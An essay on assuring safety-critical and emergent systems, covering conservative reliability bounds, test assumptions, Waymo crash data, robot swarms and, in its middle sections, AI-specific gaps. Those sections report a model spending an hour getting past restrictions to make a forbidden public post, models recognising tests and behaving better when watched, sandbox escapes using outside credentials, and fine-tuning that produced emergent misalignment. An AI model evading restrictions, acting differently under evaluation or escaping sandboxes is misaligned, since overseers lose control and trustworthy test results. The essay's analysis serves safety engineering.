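During the licensing of Sizewell B in the early 1990s, the original target for the software in the main protection system was 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported it with enough confidence. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole, partly because the hard-wired backup could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted the less demanding target. At one stage, people seem to have reasoned that they were fairly confident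 of 1 in 10,000, so 1 in 1,000 was cautious enough to treat as true.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked whether such reasoning is ever justified. Their method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, considers every set of beliefs consistent with the assessor's one statement and uses the most pessimistic.

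Suppose the assessor has confidence 1 − *x* that the failure probability is below *y*. The worst case puts all of that confidence at *y* itself, the top of the permitted range. It puts the remaining doubt, *x*, on a system that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For 95% confidence in a claim of 1 in 1,000, this gives 0.05 + 0.001 − 0.00005 = 0.05095, or about 1 in 20. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% doubt, so improving the claim to 1 in a million at the same confidence would still leave about 1 in 20. To support a figure of 1 in 1,000 this way, the assessor would have to be 99.91% confident in a claim of 1 in 10,000.

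The result is usually absurd as a description of a real system, because hardly anyone who doubts a claim of 1 in 1,000 believes that the alternative is a system that never works. But the assessor has not ruled that out, and the formula shows how much a safety claim depends on what assessors leave unstated.

Even a short test rules out the worst possibilities. If the same system then meets 100 representative demands without failing, the method's worst case falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 840, and after 1,000 demands it falls to about 1 in 980. No amount of testing takes it below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor stated no belief about values better than that.

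The bound can fall below this floor if the assessor gives some probability, however small, to the system having no faults. It then keeps falling as failure-free demands accumulate. This is close to Rushby's explanation of why aircraft certification has worked. According to Bishop and colleagues, an expert might plausibly believe that a very simple system with some formal proof of its correctness has no faults. It is hard to see what would justify the same belief about a large trained network, so its developers probably cannot rely on this argument.

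Another remedy is a weaker claim held with more confidence. Strigini (2025) calls these "backup claims" and defends regulators who like to see them in a safety case even when they look superfluous. Suppose the assessor, besides being 95% confident of 1 in 1,000, is 99.9% confident that the system fails less than once in 10 demands. The worst case becomes

(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.049 × 0.1) + (0.001 × 1) = 0.00685,

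or about 1 in 146. A crude claim that almost nobody doubts has improved the result by a factor of seven, without a single test.

A set of beliefs that gives a conservative estimate of the chance of failure on the next demand may give an optimistic estimate of the chance of surviving the next thousand, so an engineer cannot simply scale up the figure for one demand. The inputs to these estimates also remain judgements. IEC 61508 sets a failure band for each safety integrity level but gives no guidance on how confident anyone should be that a system falls inside it.

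### What the statistics assume

All these calculations share some assumptions about the tests. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, 4,602 failure-free demands support a claim, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure per demand is at most 1 in 1,000. They state that the most important assumptions are that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. The system must also stay the same, and the engineer must learn something new from each test.

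Tests statistically represent real use only if each situation occurs as often in the test as it will in service. Even a small mismatch can make the reliability estimate badly wrong. For example, suppose a car crashes once in 10 million km on dry roads and once in 10,000 km on snow. If 0.01% of the test distance is on snow, the car averages one crash in about 9 million km. In a city where 5% of the distance is on snow, the same car would average one crash in about 200,000 km, a crash rate roughly 46 times higher. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

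This assumption is harder to justify for trained systems. Developers often use them in settings such as city streets, where nobody can list every situation that matters, and without that list it is hard to say what a representative sample would contain. Burton and McDermid add that the hardest conditions to predict are complex combinations of the state of the world and the state of the system. An engineer will think to test a camera in low sun, but might not think to combine low sun with a wet road and a cyclist partly hidden by a turning van. Some AI systems may also behave differently when they can detect that they are being tested.

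Engineers can easily overstate how independent their trials are. Suppose a vision system passes 40,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are independent, the bound puts the failure probability below about 1 in 13,000. But if the images come from 400 video clips of 100 nearly identical frames each, the engineer has closer to 400 independent tests, and the bound is about 1 in 130. Copies of a trained system are also less independent than they look, because cars with the same network tend to fail in the same situations, whereas human drivers make different mistakes.

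Using an operating record as evidence assumes that the system hasn't changed, which is reasonable for a relief valve but not for software updated every few weeks. Strictly, the count of failure-free operation restarts at zero with each update. Engineers can sometimes argue that a change to conventional code affects only one module, which lets them keep part of the old record. Retraining a network can change its response to any input, including those it used to handle well, so its developers have less basis for carrying results over. They can rerun old tests on the new version, but not the miles that earlier versions drove on the road.

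Finally, testers have to notice the failures. Testers of an insulin pump know the right dose and can measure the dose delivered. For a trained vision system, the right answer is usually a label that a person has given an image, and some of those labels are wrong. If testers catch only 80% of failures at random, the 3/*r* bound rises to 3.75/*r*, which is manageable. If they always miss one kind of failure, more testing will never reveal it. The problem is worse for systems that write text or give advice, because experts may disagree about whether an answer was a failure.

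Unnoticed failures and the mismatch between tests and real use seem the most serious of these problems, because longer testing fixes neither. Engineers can often make trials less dependent on each other by collecting more varied data, and they can freeze a system's software if they are willing to accept the drawbacks.

### Lowering a test score to allow for doubts

Some researchers try to quantify these doubts. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and focused on signs for construction sites, where an automated car should hand control back to its driver. The network found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, giving it a recall (the share of real cases found) of 98%.

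They used subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For *s* successes and *f* failures, belief is *s*/(*s* + *f* + 2), disbelief is *f*/(*s* + *f* + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. The 2 is a convention that stops a small sample from producing near-certainty. For the signs, belief is 0.975, disbelief is 0.021 and uncertainty is 0.004. The 95% interval for the true recall runs from 95.6% to 99.1%, so 98% looks optimistic based on sample size alone.

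Next they allowed for imperfect trust in the measurement by multiplying belief and disbelief by the degree of trust and adding the amount removed to uncertainty. Doubt about the network's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, lowered the bottom of the interval to 94%. They then considered test data that missed some of the conditions in which the car would drive. The bottom of the interval was 91% with 99% coverage and 70% with 90% coverage.

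A larger test does not remove this kind of doubt. Suppose that another detector passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5%, and that its safety requirement is 98%. On sample size alone, the interval runs from about 99.4% to 99.6%, and the detector passes easily. Now let the engineer have 99% trust in the labels and 99.5% trust in the way the images were sampled. The opinion becomes

- belief: 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.980
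- disbelief: 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005
- uncertainty: the remaining 0.015.

Subjective logic counts half of the uncertainty as success when nothing else is known, so the expected recall is 98.76%. That still meets the requirement, but the lower end of the 95% interval falls to about 96.3%, below the requirement. The 1.5 percentage points of doubt reduce the weight of 40,000 tests to that of about 131. Another million images from the same source, labelled by the same people, would barely change the interval.

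The 98.76% should not be taken too literally, because it depends on the convention of splitting uncertainty in half and on trust figures that an engineer may have little basis for choosing. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further studies must show how well these intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty. The method is more convincing as a way to decide where to spend money. For this detector, an audit of the labels would be far more useful than further testing.

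### The record of driverless taxis

The best evidence that operating records can support a claim about a trained system comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose cars rely heavily on neural networks. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) analysed all the company's driving without a human at the wheel up to the end of January 2025. They worked at Waymo, but took the crash data from reports that American law requires the company to file. For comparison, they estimated how often human drivers crash in the same places, on the same types of road and in similar vehicles.

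Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). They had 96% fewer intersection collisions with other vehicles in which any injury was reported (87% to 99%), and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). The cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven types of crash studied.

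This is strong evidence, and researchers could gather it without explaining how the networks work. The cars carried real passengers on real streets, so the problem of making tests representative largely disappears for those streets. Serious crashes are hard to overlook, and even at the cautious end of the interval, the cars had 39% fewer of the worst crashes than the human benchmark. Critics can fairly question the benchmark, because people do not report every minor crash and researchers have to estimate the missing ones. But the error in that estimate would have to be very large to account for a 96% reduction.

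The headline figures cover a narrower range of conditions than they appear to. The cars drove in parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, none of which gets much snow, and the comparison covers ordinary streets, not motorways. Waymo also updated its software during the period, so the figures describe a series of versions and give only indirect evidence about the next one.

Deaths are too rare for this record of 56.7 million miles to show whether the cars have a lower death rate than the American average. That average is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*r* rule a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to claim with 95% confidence that its cars do better. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 56.7 million miles is about 2.8 million hours of driving. Even with no failures in that time, the record would support a claim of only about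 one failure in a million hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner is a thousand times stricter.

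## Why does the conventional argument break down for emergent systems?

When a conventional system's operating record is too short to support a claim, its engineers can argue from the design, because the designers wrote the specification and know how the parts fit together. The engineers of an emergent system lack much of this knowledge, so the conventional argument fails at several points, and more testing does not always help.

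### Five gaps

A car's automatic brakes may rely on a neural network to detect pedestrians. Conventional verification would compare the network with a specification that defines a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels. Nobody knows how to write that specification, which is why developers train a network instead. Their labelled images define the task only by example, but a person carrying a mattress is a pedestrian even if no training image shows one. The developers can require the network to find 98% of the pedestrians in a test set, but this target does not restrict which 2% it may miss.

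*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) calls this the semantic gap: the normal conditions for specifying completely what the system should do are absent. It also describes a responsibility gap, where the normal conditions for holding people morally responsible for harm are absent. In the pedestrian example, the semantic gap leads to the responsibility gap, because no engineer decided that the car should ignore people with mattresses.

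The table compares the semantic gap with four other places where the conventional argument needs knowledge that engineers of emergent systems may not have.

| The argument needs | Conventional system | Emergent system | What loses its support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete specification | Engineers write down what the autopilot must do in each mode | Training data and an objective stand in for the specification | Verification |
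| Requirements for each part | Each sensor and valve has its own requirement | Nobody gave any weight a job, or the behaviour of a group does not follow from its members' rules | Traceability |
| A known environment | Engineers describe the aeroplane, the weather and the crew | Customers choose the use after the developer has finished | Hazard analysis and the design basis |
| Changes with local effects | A change to one module can leave the others alone | Further training can alter the response to any input | Reuse of earlier evidence |
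| The same behaviour in tests and in use | A relief valve cannot detect a test | Some AI models can | Statistics from tests |

The second gap affects trained networks and groups of agents differently. The parts of a trained network have no requirements of their own, because training sets all the weights together. Researchers can sometimes discover afterwards what a part does, but no designer assigned it that function. In a group of agents, each member can meet a clear requirement while the group still causes harm. A rule that no agent may pay out more than £1,000 does not stop a hundred agents from paying the same fraudster £100,000 in total.

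The missing environment is mainly a problem for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build into their products. In terms of the eight steps for an autopilot, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that learning makes it hard to write the specification and verify the product, while generality makes the earlier steps hard. The developer of a foundation model does not know whether a customer will use it to summarise letters or to help run a chemical plant. The customer knows the plant but knows little about the model, so neither can do a full hazard analysis alone.

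Some developers respond by analysing a few worst cases, such as help with weapons. Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody has explained how developers selected these cases, and that minor harms can become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale. Nuclear engineers can cover a whole class of events by designing for the largest credible tsunami, but developers of a system that accepts any text have no obvious equivalent, because there is no scale for ranking inputs from mild to severe.

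The environment also includes everything that a customer connects to the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that prompts, retrieved documents and software tools can all change a model's behaviour, so nobody can assess its safety separately from them. They add that a supplier may update a model without telling the companies that depend on it. Unlike an airline, which knows which version of the flight software it has certified, a company that rents access to a model may not know when its safety case no longer describes the product.

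### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that a small change can alter behaviour everywhere comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original experiment found misaligned answers, meaning ones that conflict with the conduct the developers intended, in 20% of replies to eight selected questions and 6% of replies to 48 questions fixed in advance.

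In a control experiment, Betley's group kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it as material for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. A reviewer who looked only at the code in the two training sets would have had no reason to expect different results.

Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and they have since reproduced it many times, though its size is hard to predict. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside the training data. For each kind, they calculated

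(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before).

A result of 0 means fine-tuning changed nothing, and 1 means the model now misbehaves in every answer. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It had no clear relationship to model size, so an engineer who had tested one of these models would have learned little about the next.

The results at both extremes call for some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. The fine-tuning method left a large part of Qwen's unusual architecture untouched, which may be why almost nothing changed. The experimenters trained each combination only once. But a safety case would have to get details like these right, and nobody could have worked them out from a specification.

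The same experiments show how easily a standard test can miss the damage. On the eight questions from the original study, the models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on average, although their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

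A developer who finds the problem may try to dilute the bad data with good data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, the models appeared almost free of misalignment, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. The paper then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as Python text, a format that resembled the insecure code used in training.

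| Share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o under 0.4%, GPT-4.1 under 2.1% | GPT-4o 22.3%, GPT-4.1 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o under 0.4%, GPT-4.1 under 2.1% | GPT-4o 25.0%, GPT-4.1 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, a mixture with 20% bad data did nearly as much harm as one with 90%. On some questions, the rate of bad answers peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and fell as that share rose further. Engineers who test a beam at two loads can usually estimate how it will behave at a load between them, but these results don't support a similar estimate for mixtures of data. Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time in the Python format. That was still about ten times its rate on the standard questions, so a developer who used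 only those questions would have overestimated how well the retraining had worked.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue more hopefully in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is predictable. A network turns every prompt into a long list of numbers, and two prompts are close if their lists are similar. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance perfectly predicted how the prompts ranked by harm. This fits the Python result, since those prompts also resembled the training data.

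If Li and colleagues are right, the obstacle is ignorance, which research can reduce, and engineers already have a rough guide to where to test first. But they don't yet have a premise for a safety case. The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, measured at the network layer where it was strongest. It can help rank prompts by danger, but it doesn't give an upper bound on how often the model will fail on any of them.

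Researchers also disagree about the cause. Nadaf found evidence that fine-tuning strengthens a "persona" already present in the model. Blocking the relevant internal signals throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though it also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation because they found that a model told to play an evil character shows no similar pattern of distance and harm. Fine-tuners therefore have no agreed account like the one mechanics have of how tyres wear, but several competing ones, each supported by different models and data.

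### A hazard that the evaluations missed

The second kind of evidence concerns a capability that made an old assumption false. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

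In one case, staff had told a model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the task instructions asked for a public submission, and the model spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented one. Earlier models had stopped when they met similar restrictions. An assumption that models would stop would therefore have had good evidence from real use, until a more persistent model arrived. The assumption that pilots would quickly counter MCAS was equally easy to overlook, but neither the pilots nor the aircraft gained a new ability between the analysis and the accident.

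The episode also illustrates the problem of passing requirements down to a system's parts. Many controls on AI agents check one action at a time. OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Even if the check on each action works perfectly, showing that every action is permitted is therefore not enough to show that the outcome is permitted.

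OpenAI turned the incidents into new evaluations, added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the rest to be low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Engineers in any industry should respond to an incident this way. But a replay only tests safeguards against failures that someone has already seen, and OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

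Assumptions about independence can fail too. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated in the July incident at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

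### Models that recognise tests

When design knowledge is missing, the obvious substitute is testing, which assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the test report it published with the model, that the model generally behaved "unusually well" after noticing.

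Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. To look for this, researchers examine a network's internal signals as it runs. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure of about 29% for the share of test transcripts with unspoken signs of suspicion. It also breaks down the individual turns of the conversations:

- 83.0% showed no awareness of a test.
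- 9.4% were unclear.
- 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal signals.
- 0.8% showed awareness only in the text.
- 0.3% showed it in both.

The internal signals pointed to awareness of being tested in 6.8% of turns, but the text also revealed it in only 0.3%, or about one in 23 of those cases. The internal method missed cases too. The model openly mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and in most of these (0.8% of all turns) the internal method gave no clear sign of awareness. Either method's figure is therefore likely to be lower than the true rate.

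The problem persists in later models. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal signals can largely separate evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. Anthropic calls the rates of awareness "significant, and not always verbalized" in its card for Mythos 5. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

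On present evidence, test awareness has a real but fairly small effect on how models behave. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to passages of the system card quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*. This may mean that the model would behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse, and would protect it in real use too. The suppression also had less effect on unspoken awareness than on what the model said, so the experiment may not have removed all of the awareness's influence.

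Test recognition still biases the result towards safety every time, and a larger test of the same kind does not reduce the error. Ordinary sampling error depends on which cases happen to be in the test. It can push the result either way, and using four times as many cases roughly halves it.

Suppose that a model never fails when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *q* of them. Only the remaining tests reveal anything about its behaviour in use. After *n* tests without a failure, the usual 95% bound of 3/*n* becomes

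3 ÷ [(1 − *q*) × *n*].

If the model recognises none of the 3,000 tests, the engineer can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 29% of them, the bound weakens to about 1 in 710, which is a tolerable loss. At 90% the bound is 1 in 100, and at 100% the tests support no claim about real use.

Engineers could simply run more tests if they knew *q*, but the available measures of awareness miss many cases and can disagree. For Claude Opus 4.8, one measure rose while another pointed the other way, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*. *q* is also unlikely to be the same for every test. Staged emergencies and temptations probably look more artificial than routine requests, so *q* may be highest where a failure would matter most.

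A car tested mostly on dry roads also looks safer than it is, but an engineer can test it in snow, and improving the car does not make that test harder to run. A trained model, by contrast, may get better at recognizing tests as its general ability improves. Developers who adjust the training until test scores improve may also be unknowingly selecting for this recognition.

Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach. Most of the tasks could only be solved by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Much of this large improvement may be genuine, but the newer model also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested. The two percentages alone therefore don't establish how much of the drop reflects better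 conduct rather than better recognition of tests. For this reason, Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and studies of the model's internal signals.

Extra checks help most when they fail for different reasons. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic assessment, notes that most of the evaluators were from the same model family as the system they judged. Their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions, just as two valves from one batch may share a defect.

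### Is the difference only one of degree?

Conventional systems have emergent accidents as well. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Leveson makes a similar point with accidents in which nothing failed. In 2006, the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul described emergent misbehaviour in software systems, and Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the pattern as small, normal variations that happen to coincide and set off a disproportionate response from the system. According to *Reductionism vs Systems approach*, an essay from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, missing or wrong requirements are among the most common causes of unsafe behaviour, even when every part meets its own specification.

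Conventional systems can have the other gaps too. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their full pollution controls only during those tests. Lee and colleagues think that AI needs new kinds of safety case, but they accept that uncertainty is not unique to AI. They argue that the difference is where and when the uncertainty arises, because developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training.

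The objection is right about hazard analysis, which was already the weak half of the conventional process and is much weaker when the system is a foundation model.

The conventional argument is much less persuasive about verification for emergent systems than for aircraft, which the industry verifies well. Bloomfield and Rushby find that engineers have to fall back on random testing, deliberate attacks and similar methods for components that use machine learning, and say these methods deliver "very low confidence". Both halves of a large trained model's safety case may therefore be weak, whereas an airliner's may have only one weak half.

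Engineers of conventional systems can also usually explain an emergent failure once it has happened. London's Millennium Bridge swayed when it opened in 2000 because pedestrians adjusted their steps to small sideways movements, which made the movements larger. Engineers measured the effect, calculated how much damping would stop it and fitted dampers. Volkswagen's programmers had written the code that detected emissions tests, so investigators could find it. But researchers have produced emergent misalignment in many models and still disagree about its cause, and some of their repairs only hide it. DNV recommends that engineers model a system's composition, environment, structure and mechanisms, and considers this approach suitable for AI. Engineers know a neural network's composition and structure, including every weight, but they largely don't know its mechanisms.

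The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to rule out arguments that conventional engineers routinely rely on. It also varies widely among emergent systems. A frozen network that reads road signs in one city has a known environment, a short list of hazards and probably no way to distinguish a test from an ordinary journey. Its engineers lose the specification and the link from requirements to parts, but can keep much of the other support. The developers of a general-purpose model that changes every few months, and that customers can connect to any tool, may lose all five kinds of support.

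## What have robot swarms and automated markets taught engineers?

Designers of robot swarms and operators of electronic markets have long had to find assurance without simply writing a requirement for the whole system and passing it down to the parts, because no single robot contains the swarm's behaviour and no single trader sets the market price. Some engineers build models that predict what the whole will do from the rules its members follow. Others put a crude limit on the whole, such as a halt in trading when prices fall too fast.

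### Liveness and safety

In *Towards Dependable Swarms and a New Discipline of Swarm Engineering* (2005), Winfield, Harper and Nembrini proposed applying the methods of safety-critical engineering to swarms. They looked in swarm research for equivalents of the usual steps of analysis, design and test, and found that some of the tools existed but many did not.

A swarm's dependability can be split into liveness, meaning that the swarm does what it should, and safety, meaning that it doesn't do what it shouldn't. If robots have to surround an oil spill, liveness means that they eventually do so, and safety might mean that none of them ever hits a boat. A swarm can be safe without having liveness, for example if the robots never leave the harbour.

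Separating safety from liveness is useful because the two properties need different evidence. Engineers can limit a robot's speed and check the limit as they would for any machine, but whether the ring closes depends on all the robots together. A monitor can also detect a collision when it happens, but however long the ring stays open, it might still close later. In practice the two properties overlap, because a swarm that stops in front of a fire exit has lost its liveness and created a hazard.

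### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Swarm researchers often assumed that many identical robots made a swarm robust. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Bjerknes and Winfield tested this with ten small wheeled robots that had to reach an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect the beacon's light but not its direction. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow, and robots that drifted away turned back towards the group. Together these rules moved the swarm towards the beacon at about 12 cm a minute. The swarm needed at least five robots to move this way.

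A robot that died completely did little harm, because the others drove round it. A robot whose motors failed while its sensors and signals still worked was much worse. The others went on treating it as a member of the group, so it held them back like an anchor. The experimenters measured how long the swarm took to get clear, over ten runs of each case:

- 328 seconds if the failed robot caused no delay (a calculated baseline)
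- 387 seconds with one dead robot
- 879 seconds with one robot that had only lost its motors
- 1,279 seconds with two such robots, and the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs.

To see what this means for larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard reliability model in which the system works as long as at least *k* of its *N* parts do. If a robot runs for an average of *M* hours before failing, it is still working after *t* hours with probability *p* = e^(−*t*/*M*). The probability that the swarm still works is then

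*R* = the sum, from *i* = *k* to *N*, of C(*N*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *i*),

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. They took *M* to be 8 hours, from a two-year study of 13 other robots. With ten robots and *k* = 5, the swarm is 99.5% reliable after 100 minutes and about 71% reliable after five hours. If five working robots were always enough, adding more would keep improving these figures.

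But the partly failed robots change the calculation in two ways. Since two of them among ten often stopped the swarm, Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that 90% of the robots must work, however large the swarm. A larger swarm also takes longer to get clear. Its width grows with √*N* and its speed falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, so the time to travel half its own width grows with *N*. The 879 seconds for ten robots gives 87.9 seconds per robot. Putting these values into the formula gives the probability that at least 90% of the robots keep working for as long as the swarm needs to free itself:

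| Robots | Time to get clear | Reliability, *M* = 8 hours | Reliability, *M* = 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 97% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 89% | 99% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 51% | 98% |
| 100 | 147 minutes | under 0.01% | 63% |

I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because every constant for the swarm comes from trials with ten robots and the model treats every failure as the worst kind. The direction of the result is much better supported, and it is enough to refute the idea that swarms are robust by default, because redundancy helps only if failed parts don't interfere with working ones.

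More reliable robots are one remedy, as the last column shows. Bjerknes and Winfield also suggest that robots should detect and isolate faulty neighbours, much as an immune system does. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) tested dealing with gradual faults before they hindered the swarm, which worked at least as well as reacting to failures in almost all the cases tried.

### Checking every possible run

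Experiments and simulations only cover the runs that somebody tries. A model checker instead explores every possible run of a simplified model and, if a requirement can fail, prints a run in which it does. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied a model checker to the "alpha algorithm", a rule for keeping a swarm together by radio. A robot drives forward until it has too few neighbours in range, then turns round. When it finds the swarm again, it turns in a random direction.

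The checker tested a liveness requirement, that no robot would ever lose contact for good. The model placed two or three robots on a small grid whose edges wrapped round. The requirement held in every case with two robots moving in step, but failed in every case with three, even with a longer radio range or a rule that each robot must stay in touch with both others. In a typical failure, one robot left the other two and turned back. The pair were still in contact with each other, so they did not wait, and the third robot followed them forever at the same speed.

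Swarm researchers already knew about this flaw and had designed a better algorithm. The result is still good evidence for the method, because the checker found a real fault from the written rules alone. It also reported some faults that were probably not real. When the model let the robots move at different times, even two robots lost each other, because one could move again before the other reacted. Dixon and colleagues set those failures aside because they knew the hardware well enough to see that real robots check their contacts several times per step.

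The bigger obstacle is the number of possible states. On a grid with *n* squares per side, each robot has *n*² positions, four directions and two modes, so *r* robots have (8*n*²)ʳ possible states. On a 5 × 5 grid, that is 40,000 states for two robots, 8 million for three and about 10⁹² for forty. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) avoids part of this growth by counting how many robots are in each state instead of following each one. This can extend a result to a swarm of any size, but it relies on all the robots behaving identically.

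### The AERoS process

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, set out a full assurance process for emergent behaviour. They adapted it from AMLAS, guidance from the University of York on machine learning in autonomous systems, and illustrated it with robots that store and fetch coats at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. It has six stages:

1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the robots, the venue and the behaviour they want. They trace how one robot's failure could spread through its neighbours to become a hazard for the whole swarm, such as a blocked exit route, and write safety requirements at that level.
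2. **Requirements.** They turn these into numbers for normal operation, for partial faults and for the worst case. For example, fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area, and a robot must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest.
3. **Data.** They decide what each robot may sense and share (in the example, only with others within 5 metres), and which conditions and faults the tests must include.
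4. **Behaviour.** They write the rules for individual robots, or let an algorithm evolve them, and test whether the wanted group behaviour appears.
5. **Verification.** They choose a method to suit each requirement. Tests or simulations suit a broken wheel, which is hard to model mathematically, while a probabilistic model can estimate how long robots stand still.
6. **Deployment.** They record the expected differences between the tests and reality, then try the real swarm in a controlled place where somebody can shut all of it down.

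Each stage also produces part of a written argument in GSN, and together these parts make up the safety case.

The second stage seems the most valuable, because it replaces a specification of the robots with measurable limits on the swarm. But some of the example limits would be very hard to check. One allows less than a 0.1% increase in high-impact collisions when a tenth of the robots lose communication, and another allows less than one such collision a day when there are no faults. To distinguish a 0.1% difference from chance, an experimenter would have to count nearly 8 million collisions in each condition, which would take about 21,000 years at one collision a day.

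Abeywickrama and colleagues had an expert review the requirements and checked all but one in simulation. They did not simulate the requirement that guests carry devices that let the robots locate them, and the speed limit near guests may well depend on that requirement. The simulated arena was also only 4 metres square, which is a weak basis for claims about an event with thousands of people, given how badly the beacon swarm scaled.

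AERoS left a worked example of its whole process to future work, and nobody seems to have published one since. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) takes its requirements from AERoS and concentrates on verification, using simulation data to make its formal models more accurate.

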